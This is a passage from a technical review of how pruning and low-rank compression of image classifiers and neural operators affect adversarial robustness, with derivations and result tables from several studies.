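Some researchers have reported that structured pruning also helps against actual attacks. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing filters or whole layers made convolutional networks more robust without adversarial training. They attribute this to the pruned networks' lower capacity and reduced overfitting. The choice of attack matters for such results. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, point out that one study with a similar finding relied on FGSM, a single-step attack that can miss many harmful perturbations.

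Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one without a row penalty and one with a penalty of 0.1, which concentrated that network's weight in fewer filters. They then removed a growing share of the filters from every layer and measured clean and robust accuracy.

The network with concentrated filters never matched the unpruned baseline's clean or robust accuracy, no matter how few filters were removed. But with more pruning, the baseline's clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply, while the concentrated network kept much more of both. The concentrated network is therefore the better choice only for a developer who plans to remove many filters.

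The advice to avoid compressible networks is therefore too simple. At high pruning ratios, the ordinary network is less robust than the compressible one because pruning removes filters it needs. Its lower sensitivity before pruning doesn't help if it can no longer recognise the clean image.

### Fine-tuning after pruning

Fine-tuning may not fully repair such damage. Barsbey and colleagues pruned the adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a row penalty, then fine-tuned it until its accuracy on clean validation images stopped improving. As they pruned more, the fine-tuned network's robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy. A developer who checked only clean accuracy could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had repaired the network.

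This result alone would not be surprising, because fine-tuning on clean images does not train a network to stay robust. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers included attacked images in the fine-tuning, so forgetting the adversarial training does not fully explain it.

Barsbey and colleagues interpret the result as another case of unbalanced norms, in which fine-tuning may rebuild accuracy by making a few surviving filters very strong. A smaller network may also lack the capacity for a decision boundary that stays far from all the training images. Under both explanations, robustness should fall faster than accuracy. Fine-tuning with each layer's largest row held fixed could help distinguish between them, since it would prevent the imbalance without restoring any capacity.

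### Three repairs

The bounds on operator norms and on whole networks suggest ways of limiting the damage, and Barsbey and colleagues tested three of them.

**The same error limit for every layer.** Pruning can use a single value of ε, the share of a layer's total filter size that may be discarded, and let each layer keep as many filters as it needs to stay within that limit. Removing the same share of filters from every layer, by contrast, can ruin a layer in which most filters matter. The researchers tried values of ε until the total number of filters removed came close to their target. The following example has two layers with six filters each and a target of removing half of the twelve.

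| Filter sizes | Size lost if each layer keeps three | Filters kept at ε = 0.25 | Size lost at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 2 | 20% |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 40% | 4 | 25% |

Both rules keep six filters, but the common error reduces the worst loss in any layer from 40% to 25%.

**Less spread among the largest filters.** During training, the researchers penalised variance in length among the largest 5% of each layer's filters. This lowers β without requiring the layer to use more filters. In a layer with 512 filters, the penalty makes the lengths of about 26 more equal and leaves the rest free to shrink.

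Pruning by a common error and controlling spread clearly improved both the clean and robust accuracy of pruned networks. They are therefore useful in practice, but the gain in clean accuracy makes them weaker evidence for the theory, because a method that preserved more of the network's function would also raise both accuracies.

**Less alignment between layers.** The third repair penalises the overlap between the k strongest output directions of one layer, the columns of U, and the k strongest input directions of the next, the columns of V′. The penalty is

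‖UᵀV′‖_F²,

which is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of these directions. It is simpler than the alignment factor in the bound because it leaves out the ReLU step and the sizes of the singular values. If both layers have one dominant direction, the penalty is 1 when these directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

Penalising alignment made compressible networks clearly more robust, so reducing it can evidently help even though it did not explain the fragility of the binary MNIST networks. There must be a limit to this, because clean images also produce strong outputs along the columns of U, and a next layer that did not respond to these outputs would lose much of the information it needs. The method also adds computation because it requires singular vectors during training.

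### Pruning methods designed for robustness

Many researchers have designed pruning methods to preserve robustness, mostly without trying to control operator norms. Barsbey and colleagues tested whether two of these methods control the norms anyway. HARP learns which weights or filters to remove and how much to prune each layer, using adversarial images to judge the result. Grouped kernel pruning sorts filters into groups and removes the same kernels from every filter in a group, where a kernel is the part of a filter applied to one input channel. It doesn't use adversarial training.

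The researchers pruned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using the published code for HARP and grouped kernel pruning, then measured the layers' row-sum norms. Each method gave lower norms than its baseline. Unlike HARP, its baseline pruned all layers equally and trained on ordinary images, so adversarial training could account for some of the difference. The grouped kernel pruning comparison avoids this problem because neither that method nor its baseline, standard filter pruning, used attacked images.

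The row bound may explain the second result. Standard filter pruning removes whole rows and concentrates the weight in those that remain. Grouped kernel pruning keeps the rows but leaves fewer nonzero weights in each, which should lower the row sums. The comparison does not show that lower norms make these methods robust, especially because batch normalisation in ResNet-18 can undo differences in filter length.

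In a broader comparison, Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 robust pruning methods, found usable code for 11 and tested 168 pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. They left grouped kernel pruning out of the results because they could not get its code to work with their networks. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for three methods that remove filters from an already trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RADMM shrinks the less important weights step by step before deleting them, and PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust original.

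| Method | Before pruning | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 79.3% / 42.7% | 78.8% / 40.8% |
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 77.4% / 42.7% | 80.1% / 42.1% |
| PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 44.8% | 81.8% / 37.9% |

At 75%, all three methods had lost more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. PwoA gained half a point of clean accuracy but lost 11.6 points of robust accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning, although these three methods are meant to prevent it.

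Pruning does not always reduce robustness. On the SVHN house numbers, the robust accuracy of HARP's ResNet-18 rose from 42.1% before pruning to 46.8% with 75% removed. Piras and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10, because several methods had no code for SVHN and some networks failed to train. The most robust structured method on CIFAR-10 was TwinRep, with a robust accuracy of 45.6% at 50% pruning and 45.2% at 75%. TwinRep prunes during training, so it has no unpruned starting point.

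The benchmark also supports treating layers differently. The two strongest methods for removing single weights, HARP and FlyingBird, both adjust the sparsity of each layer. Piras and colleagues then tried plain magnitude pruning with LAMP, a rule for setting each layer's sparsity that takes little compute. At 90% sparsity, LAMP raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 from 39.7% to 42.2%, higher than some far more complicated methods. LAMP addresses the same weakness of pruning every layer equally as Barsbey and colleagues do, but without using their common error.

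At 90% sparsity, where Piras and colleagues tested both kinds of pruning, removing single weights preserved more robustness than removing filters for every method except TwinRep on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but methods that remove single weights might also do better because they have more freedom in choosing what to delete.

Differences between methods are often smaller than the errors in earlier tests. Only nine of the 26 methods came with any AutoAttack results. On CIFAR-10, published PGD results were about 2 to 6 points higher than Piras and colleagues' own AutoAttack results, where the two could be compared. Rankings also changed with attack size. Among three leading methods for removing single weights, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird to those around 8/255, and HYDRA, which learns an importance score for each weight, to larger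 ones.

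## Image classifiers trained with low-rank weights

Instead of training a large network and then compressing it, developers can store every weight matrix as a product of thinner matrices from the start, which saves memory during training as well as afterwards. Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, found that networks trained this way were less robust than full-sized ones, and attributed this to very large singular values in the low-rank matrices.

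They measured the problem with the condition number, which compares a layer's strongest direction with its weakest. Barsbey and colleagues compare the strongest direction with the layer's overall size instead. The choice matters in practice because a training method can minimize a low-rank layer's condition number and still leave it more sensitive than a full-rank layer.

### The condition number

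The condition number of a matrix, written κ, is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A low-rank matrix has some singular values of zero. Researchers who study low-rank training leave these out of the ratio, so a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 0 has κ = 2.

The condition number of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a small relative change in its input. If changing the input by 1% can change the output by at most 5%, the condition number is 5.

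For a square linear layer with no singular values of zero, the two definitions agree:

1. A perturbation a grows by at most the largest singular value, so ‖Wa‖ ≤ σ₁‖a‖.
2. The clean input x shrinks to no less than the smallest singular value times its length, so ‖Wx‖ ≥ σₙ‖x‖.
3. Dividing the first line by the second gives ‖Wa‖/‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖a‖/‖x‖.

Applying the same argument to every step of a network f gives the bound that Savostianova and colleagues use:

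κ(f) ≤ ∏ κ(W) × ∏ κ(φ),

where the first product runs over the weight matrices and the second over the non-linear steps φ. Multiplying a layer by 10 leaves κ(W) unchanged, so the bound needs no separate control for the scale of the weights. It also concerns the quantity that rose with the penalty in the MNIST experiment, the change in a representation relative to its length.

### Where the bound breaks down

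Step 2 fails for a low-rank layer. For example, take a matrix that keeps the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and sets the second to zero. Its only nonzero singular value is 1, so κ = 1 and the bound implies that relative changes never grow. But the matrix maps (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0), and adding 0.01 to the input's first coordinate doubles the output. A 1% change in the input therefore causes a 100% change in the output, and this ratio grows without limit as the first coordinate approaches zero.

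Every low-rank square matrix maps some nonzero inputs to zero, and these inputs lie in its null space. Multiplying κ by ‖x‖/‖Vᵀx‖ repairs the bound, where V holds the layer's input directions with nonzero singular values. This factor is 100 in the example, but only 1.1 for an input that has 90% of its length in the directions the layer keeps. The original bound is therefore nearly right if training keeps the directions that matter for real images, but it is not guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary input.

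ReLU causes a similar problem. It turns (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so adding 0.01 to the second coordinate again changes the input by 1% and doubles the output. Savostianova and colleagues leave ReLU out of their list of suitable non-linear steps, although VGG16, the network in their main comparison, normally uses it. Leaky ReLU has a finite condition number because it multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.01, the condition number is 100, and the 15 non-linear steps of VGG16 would together contribute a factor of 10³⁰.

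Even a valid bound on relative change would not be enough to determine whether a prediction is safe. If two classes have scores of 100 and 99, a relative change of about 0.5% makes them tie, by moving each score 0.5 towards the other. A large κ can also have a harmless cause. A layer with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 0.001 has κ = 1,000, but in the worst case it stretches inputs no more than a layer with four singular values of 1. The condition number is a useful measure of how evenly a layer stretches inputs in different directions, but experiments are needed to determine whether evenness helps.

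### Clamping the singular values

Savostianova and colleagues propose a training method called CondLR, which limits the condition number directly. It writes each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ. The r columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are those of V, and S is a small r-by-r matrix. Since U and V do not stretch anything, W and S have the same nonzero singular values. Training then works as follows:

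1. The developer chooses the rank r and a limit on the condition number.
2. Each training step updates U and V while keeping their columns at right angles.
3. The step also updates S, computes its singular values and moves any that lie outside a permitted interval to the nearest end of it.

Suppose the interval runs from 1 to 1.5 and the singular values are 3, 1.2 and 0.4. Clamping changes them to 1.5, 1.2 and 1, which lowers κ from 7.5 to 1.5.

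The table shows the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under an FGSM attack of size 0.006.

| Training method | Weights removed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sized | 0% | 46.4% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 38.6% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 32.3% |
| CondLR | 50% | 52.1% |
| CondLR | 80% | 42.4% |

CondLR was more robust than plain low-rank training at both sizes, and at 50% compression it was also more robust than the full-sized network. However, the attack was weak, because FGSM takes a single step and a perturbation of 0.006 is about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual 8/255. The networks also differed in clean accuracy, so the gaps do not come from the attack alone.

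CondLR lost almost ten points between 50% and 80% compression. This fits the lower bound on a layer's spectral norm, which rises as the rank falls. The bound is F/√r for a layer of rank r and Frobenius norm F. A layer reaches it exactly when κ = 1, so clamping can lower the spectral norm to this bound but no further. For a square layer stored as U, S and V, removing 50% of the weights leaves a rank of about 22% of the width, and removing 80% leaves about 10%. At a fixed Frobenius norm, this drop in rank raises the bound by about 53%.

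The condition number also limits how far a layer can be above the minimum. The spectral norm is highest when one singular value equals σ₁ and all the others equal σ₁/κ, which gives

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖_F / √(1 + (r − 1)/κ²).

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the singular values of one layer of VGG16 after full-rank and low-rank training. The first two rows of the table use the ranks and condition numbers from that paper, and the last row shows the same low-rank layer with a condition number of 1.

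| Layer | Rank | κ | Possible spectral norm at Frobenius norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | 128 | 1.97 | 0.089 to 0.172 |
| Low-rank | 64 | 3.38 | 0.126 to 0.392 |
| Low-rank, all singular values equal | 64 | 1 | 0.125 |

A perfectly conditioned layer of rank 64 could be more or less sensitive than the full-rank layer, depending on how uneven the full-rank layer's singular values are. This is one way CondLR could beat a full-sized network at moderate compression but lose to it at stronger compression.

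The two accounts of fragility are linked because the condition number κ depends only on the spread β when k in the definition of spread is set to the rank. The smallest nonzero singular value is then (1 − β)σ₁, so κ = 1/(1 − β), and lowering one lowers the other. The upper bound of Barsbey and colleagues also has a separate term for k, which clamping does not change.

### A penalty in place of a hard limit

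CondLR requires a developer to choose the rank in advance. If the choice is poor, as Schotthöfer and colleagues point out, forcing the singular values into a fixed interval can lower accuracy. Their method, RobustDLRT, replaces the hard limit with a penalty and adjusts the rank of each layer during training. It builds on dynamical low-rank training, which also uses the form W = USVᵀ. Each round has three stages:

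1. **Widening.** The method computes how the loss changes with U and V, adds these gradients to U and V as new columns, and puts all the columns at right angles again. The layer can now use up to 2r directions, including those in which a change would lower the loss fastest.
2. **Training the core.** It rewrites S as a 2r-by-2r matrix in the wider set of directions and trains only this matrix, for ten steps in the experiments.
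3. **Truncation.** It computes the singular values of the new S and discards the smallest ones, as long as their combined size stays below a threshold. The experiments set this threshold at 5% to 10% of the layer's Frobenius norm.

A layer's rank therefore grows if training finds many useful directions and shrinks if it doesn't. The method never has to assemble the full matrix W.

In the VGG16 layer above, low-rank training without a penalty raised the largest singular value from 1.86 to 2.78 and lowered the smallest from 0.94 to 0.82. Most of the increase in κ therefore came from the rise in the largest singular value, which both accounts associate with fragility.

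The penalty applies during the second stage. It equals a constant β (unrelated to the spread) times

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, with α² = ‖S‖_F²/r,

where I is the identity matrix. The number α² is the average of the squared singular values, so R measures how far they are from being equal. More precisely, R is √r times their standard deviation. For singular values of 2 and 1, the squares are 4 and 1, their average is 2.5, and R = √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12.

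A small R guarantees a small condition number:

1. The largest and smallest squared singular values differ by at most √2 · R, because their deviations from the average both count towards R.
2. Dividing by the smallest gives κ² − 1 ≤ √2 · R/σᵣ².
3. Since log κ² is at most κ² − 1, it follows that κ ≤ exp(R/(√2 σᵣ²)).

The bound is informative only when the singular values are already close to equal. For singular values of 2 and 1, the bound is 4.5 and the true κ is 2. For the unpenalised VGG16 layer, where κ is 3.38, the bound is at least 186.

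Unlike κ, the penalty depends on scale. Halving both singular values in the example lowers R from 2.12 to 0.53 but leaves κ at 2. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by shrinking the weights, as it can with the nuclear norm and ordinary group lasso. In the layer where Schotthöfer and colleagues plot both quantities, κ fell along with R and approached 1 under stronger penalties. Without a penalty, κ passed 1,000 after a few iterations.

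### Aerial photographs and CIFAR-10

Schotthöfer and colleagues report compressing networks by more than 94% while matching or exceeding the adversarial accuracy of uncompressed networks. They tested VGG16, the shallower VGG11 and a vision transformer, an image classifier built on self-attention, all pretrained on ImageNet. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and UCM, which has 2,100 aerial photographs of places such as harbours and car parks in 21 classes. The networks had no adversarial training, and most results are averages over ten runs.

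The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of their FGSM attack, with ε = 0.3.

| Network and images | Weights removed | Full-sized | Low-rank, no penalty | Low-rank, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 95.8% | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| VGG11, UCM | 94.6% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 32.9% |
| Transformer, UCM | 87.9% | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
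| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 31.8% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

The penalty helped in all six cases, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full-sized network's. But only the least compressed network, the CIFAR-10 transformer, outperformed its full-sized version. At ε = 0.05, three of the six penalised networks did so, and at ε = 0.1 two did. The claim of full recovery is therefore accurate for some networks under weaker attacks. On UCM, the transformer recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost through low-rank training.

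A fairer comparison applies the same penalty to the full-sized network. When Schotthöfer and colleagues did this for VGG16 on UCM, its accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 55.0% to 68.0% at the best penalty strength. The best compressed network, also trained with the penalty, reached 53.3%, almost 15 points lower. This gap is expected if the penalty evens out the singular values while the lower rank keeps the spectral norm high, although the smaller network may also have lost capacity. The paper gives the unpenalised full-sized network's clean accuracy as 92.4% in one place and 94.4% in another, so the penalty either didn't reduce it or reduced it by about two points.

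The attacks are also less demanding than AutoAttack. The attack the paper calls l2-FGSM divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε, so the largest change to any input value is ε. The l2 length of the perturbation then depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the image, and can be anywhere from ε to 443ε for a UCM photograph with 196,608 colour values. Attacks on two networks at the same ε may therefore use perturbations of different l2 lengths.

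The other two attacks take five steps each. Jitter adds random noise to the model's class probabilities before computing the loss. Against its stronger setting, the penalised networks did better than the unpenalised low-rank ones, but again only the CIFAR-10 transformer beat its full-sized version. Mixup's loss also covers darker copies of the image, with all values divided by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The gains were most striking against this attack, with VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.75 rising from 16.1% at full size to 81.3% with low-rank weights and the penalty.

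The network's true robust accuracy at a limit of 0.75 is at most about 33%, not the 81.3% measured with Mixup. With the same penalty strength, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.8% without changing any value by more than 0.3, and those perturbations are also allowed at a limit of 0.75. Mixup failed to find most of the harmful perturbations. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that a better condition number protects against Mixup's use of rescaled images, but they did not test this.

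They also chose the best penalty strength separately for each attack. For VGG16 on UCM, it was 0.075 against FGSM, 0.2 against Jitter and 0.15 against Mixup. The best figures for the three attacks therefore come from three different networks, but a developer can deploy only one of them.

### What the right angles contribute

Penalising S controls W only if the columns of U and V are orthogonal. LoRA, a common method that trains the thin factors directly, does not enforce this. To test how much this matters, Schotthöfer and colleagues applied the same penalty to LoRA and compared VGG16 networks of nearly equal size on UCM at ε = 0.1.

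| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDLRT, no penalty | 93.9% | 72.4% | 0.77 |
| RobustDLRT, with penalty | 94.6% | 78.7% | 0.83 |
| LoRA, with penalty | 88.6% | 73.8% | 0.83 |

They conclude that the right angles improve adversarial performance significantly. But the attack succeeded on the same share of correctly classified images in both penalised networks, so the benefit appears to be in clean accuracy.

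Comparisons between papers are harder still. Schotthöfer and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of VGG16 at an attack size of 0.006 and measured 53.7% accuracy for the full-sized network, seven points more than Savostianova and colleagues had reported. RobustDLRT reached 54.2% with 94% of the weights removed. The listed results for CondLR were lower, at 50.2% with 50% compression and 36.7% with 80%, but they came from an earlier paper's table. A difference in training that moves the baseline by seven points could also change CondLR's results.

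### Attacks made for another network

An attacker may know a model's architecture without knowing that its developer compressed it. Schotthöfer and colleagues therefore created adversarial images with the full-sized VGG16 and tested the low-rank versions on them. At ε = 1, the full-sized network classified 33.2% of the images correctly, the unpenalised low-rank network 76.0% and the penalised one 84.8%.

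Most of this gap arises because the perturbations were made for the full-sized network's weights and then also used to test the other networks. A separately trained full-sized network would be a better comparison, because it too might resist images made for the first one.

Two of the three researchers were later less optimistic. In *Exploring Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Low-rank Constrained Neural Networks*, Park, Schotthöfer and Schnake conclude that low-rank training does not sufficiently defend against attackers who lack the low-rank weights, and that it can do worse than a full-sized baseline. Controlling the singular values during training still improved robustness. Attackers who can query the compressed model have further options, such as the NES attack used on a small CIFAR-10 network.

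### Lowering the rank at a fixed size

RobustDLRT adapts the rank and scale of every layer, so its results cannot isolate the effect of rank. Barsbey and colleagues come closer to isolating it with the fully connected CIFAR-10 network of four 2,000-unit layers. They replaced its weight matrices with low-rank products and trained versions with different ranks, holding each layer's Frobenius norm fixed. They then attacked the networks using AutoPGD, with perturbations limited to an l2 norm of 0.125.

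Robust accuracy clearly fell as the networks became more compressible. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the result. The prediction is unusually firm here because, with the Frobenius norm fixed, lowering a layer's rank from 2,000 to 50 raises the smallest possible spectral norm by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. The actual spectral norm of a trained layer would probably rise by less.

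ResNet-18 showed the same decline on CIFAR-10, where the researchers replaced the convolutional layers with factorised ones and used ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. Weight decay on the factors may itself make the remaining singular values more uneven, because it acts much like the nuclear norm penalty from the first MNIST experiment. If W = AB, the smallest possible value of (‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²)/2 is the sum of W's singular values. This might be one reason why plain low-rank training often produces poorly conditioned layers.

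Low rank also made the networks more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, just as row concentration had made them more vulnerable to l2 attacks.

Adversarial training did not remove the effect. Barsbey and colleagues repeated their two row-concentration experiments with spectrally compressible networks and l2 attacks, and found the same pattern. Networks trained on attacked images from the start were more robust overall, but greater compressibility still lowered their robust accuracy. Fine-tuning already trained networks on attacked images did not eliminate this disadvantage either. These experiments used ordinary adversarial training without controlling the singular values, so they don't show how much more a penalty such as R would help.

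Three research groups, using attacks of different strengths, found that plain low-rank training lowers robustness on CIFAR-10 and that evening out the singular values restores part of it. The remaining loss depends on the rank, the full-sized network used for comparison, and whether that network's conditioning is also improved.

### Concentrated sensitivity in a simulated heat exchanger

Concentration determines only how a model's sensitivity is distributed, so a model with highly concentrated sensitivity can still be hard to damage. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case outside image classification, in neural operators. These networks take in the conditions of a physical system and predict whole fields such as pressure and velocity. Engineers use them as fast substitutes for simulations.

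The system was a heat exchanger of a kind studied for nuclear reactors. Each model predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flow at 100 points along a wall. The researchers compared four model designs with almost equal errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test data.

The attack could change only a few inputs, each within a physically plausible range. It used differential evolution, a gradient-free search method that repeatedly combines and improves a set of candidate perturbations. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted fields by more than 30%.

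To measure concentration, Roy and colleagues computed how strongly the whole output responds to each input i, called sᵢ here, and combined these sensitivities into an effective number of sensitive inputs:

d = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

d ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to 102, when all inputs matter equally. The table shows the results. Its fourth column, the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, is a rough estimate from the published averages.

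| Model | d | Average sensitivity per input | Overall sensitivity | Success, 1 input changed | Success, 3 inputs changed | Success, 10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

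POD-DeepONet had the most concentrated sensitivity, but it was far less vulnerable than S-DeepONet when three inputs were changed. Roy and colleagues explain this by its small amplification, since its average sensitivity per input was the lowest of the four. They add that it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which may prevent the largest distortions. They conclude that vulnerability depends on both the concentration and the magnitude of sensitivity. The bound of Barsbey and colleagues similarly multiplies a term for structure by the Frobenius norm.

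But the average sensitivity exaggerates the difference in magnitude. In POD-DeepONet, about 100 of the 102 inputs have almost no effect, which pulls the average down however strong the others are. Overall sensitivity, the measure of magnitude in the paper's theorem, is only about a quarter lower in POD-DeepONet than in S-DeepONet, so low amplification is at most part of the explanation.

The number of inputs the attacker may change probably matters more. With one change allowed, POD-DeepONet was the most vulnerable model and S-DeepONet came second, as the concentration of their sensitivity would suggest. Changing more inputs hardly helped the attacker against POD-DeepONet, because only one input had much influence and it could not leave its permitted range. S-DeepONet had about four sensitive inputs, and an attacker could change several of them together. Random changes to three inputs succeeded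 against S-DeepONet only 1% of the time, so ordinary noise tests would have missed the weakness.

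## Networks with nine-tenths or more of their weights removed

Unstructured pruning, which deletes single weights, can make a layer sparse without concentrating its remaining weight in a few neurons or singular directions. The row bound of Barsbey and colleagues predicts that such pruning helps against l-infinity attacks. But deleting a weight can raise the spectral norm, and a network with 5% of its weights may have too few left for the task. In experiments on image classifiers, robustness often survives substantial unstructured pruning and then falls, sometimes before clean accuracy does. Proposed explanations include badly conditioned matrices and too few parameters.

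### An early argument that sparsity helps

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, began with linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of a score w·x. An image's distance from the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂ measured in the l2 norm and |w·x|/‖w‖₁ in the l-infinity norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Sparsity makes ‖w‖₁ small relative to ‖w‖₂, so it should help against l-infinity attacks only. Results on MNIST were consistent with this. In a classifier of 1s and 7s, removing a third of the weights lowered the average l2 distance from 2.010 to 2.001.

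For ReLU networks, they proved a result that covers both kinds of attack. It deletes each weight before the last layer at random, independently and with probability α, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, near a given image, of the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's. Averaged over the random deletions,

average L ≤ c · (1 − η).

For l2 attacks, c is the product of the unpruned layers' Frobenius norms and the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. Since η grows with α, the bound falls as the network gets sparser.

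But the fall is negligible for networks of ordinary width. In the proof, η comes from the chance that the deletions switch off every neuron in the last hidden layer. A neuron counts as off only if each of its incoming connections is either deleted or comes from an inactive neuron. Suppose that layer has 100 neurons, each receiving connections from 300 others, half of them inactive. With 90% of the weights deleted, the chance that a given neuron counts as off is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. The chance that all 100 do is effectively zero.

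The same assumptions support a much stronger bound. Random deletion multiplies a layer's expected squared Frobenius norm by 1 − α, so the average L is at most c multiplied by √(1 − α) for each pruned layer. At α = 0.9, each pruned layer multiplies the bound by about 0.32. But this bound requires random deletion and unchanged surviving weights. Guo and colleagues removed the smallest weights, which lowers the Frobenius norm much less, and then retrained the network, which lets the surviving weights grow.

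Small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, pruned and retrained over many rounds, at first became more robust to both l2 and l-infinity attacks, then less robust at high sparsity. The fall in l2 robustness sometimes came before any loss of clean accuracy. A penalty that made neurons inactive more often, without deleting weights, produced a similar rise and fall. In one MNIST network, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% with 45% of the neurons in the last hidden layer inactive to 39.9% with 76% inactive, then fell to 21.0% with 95% inactive.

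They also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from earlier compression research, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5. The last column gives the average l2 length of the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM, before and after | l2 perturbation needed, before and after |
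|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 26.6%, 38.2% | 1.39, 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 78.9%, 67.9% | 2.72, 1.74 |

LeNet-300-100 gained l-infinity robustness and lost l2 robustness, as expected if sparse rows protect mainly against l-infinity attacks, but LeNet-5 lost both kinds. Guo and colleagues warn developers against "over-pruning" and advise them to check robustness even when clean accuracy looks competitive. Their evidence for the initial rise in robustness is weaker, because FGSM and DeepFool can miss harmful perturbations and none of the networks had adversarial training. They mention two other studies from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

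### Sparsity and errors on new images

A network that resists attacks on its training images may still fail when new images are attacked. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures of sparsity to bound the additional error on new images under l-infinity attacks.

- **Effective sparsity** describes the weights of one neuron. It is (√|w₁| + √|w₂| + …)² divided by |w₁| + |w₂| + …. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 1.6.
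- **Effective joint sparsity** describes a layer. It is the sum of all the layer's absolute weights divided by its row-sum norm. It equals 4 for four equally heavy neurons and approaches 1 if a single neuron dominates.

Lower values of either measure tighten the bound, because the layer then has an accurate approximation with few nonzero weights. There are fewer such approximations to choose from, so it is less likely that any of them does well on the training images by chance.

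Neuron compressibility improves the second measure, although Barsbey and colleagues found it harmful. The two results are compatible because Balda and colleagues first rescale every layer to a row-sum norm of 1. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with a single weight of 1. Replacing them with one neuron that has a weight of 2 keeps the Frobenius norm at 2 but doubles the row-sum norm. Rescaling the new layer to a row-sum norm of 1 halves its weights, which halves all the network's scores and margins. The bound also depends on how many training images have a margin under attack below a threshold γ, which must be more than four times the attack size. Concentrating weight in fewer neurons therefore improves the sparsity term but can worsen the margin term.

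The bound applies to the sparse approximation, not to the original network. In a small experiment, Balda and colleagues trained one three-layer MNIST network normally for half the training time and then introduced attacked images. The network's error under attack fell, as did the bound and both sparsity measures. They conclude that inducing sparsity makes networks more robust, but they changed the training method and observed the sparsity, so the experiment tested how training on attacked images affects sparsity.

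### Choosing which weights to delete

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights on the assumption that they matter little, which may be false under attack. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed learning which weights to delete from an adversarially trained network. Each weight gets an importance score, initially proportional to its value. The method computes the loss on attacked images using only the weights with the largest scores, then adjusts all the scores to lower that loss. After 20 epochs it deletes the low-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest.

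The table gives the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255. The unpruned network reached 51.9%. Adversarial training used 500,000 additional images, so these figures are not comparable with results from training on CIFAR-10 alone.

| Weights removed | Sparse from the start | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
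| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

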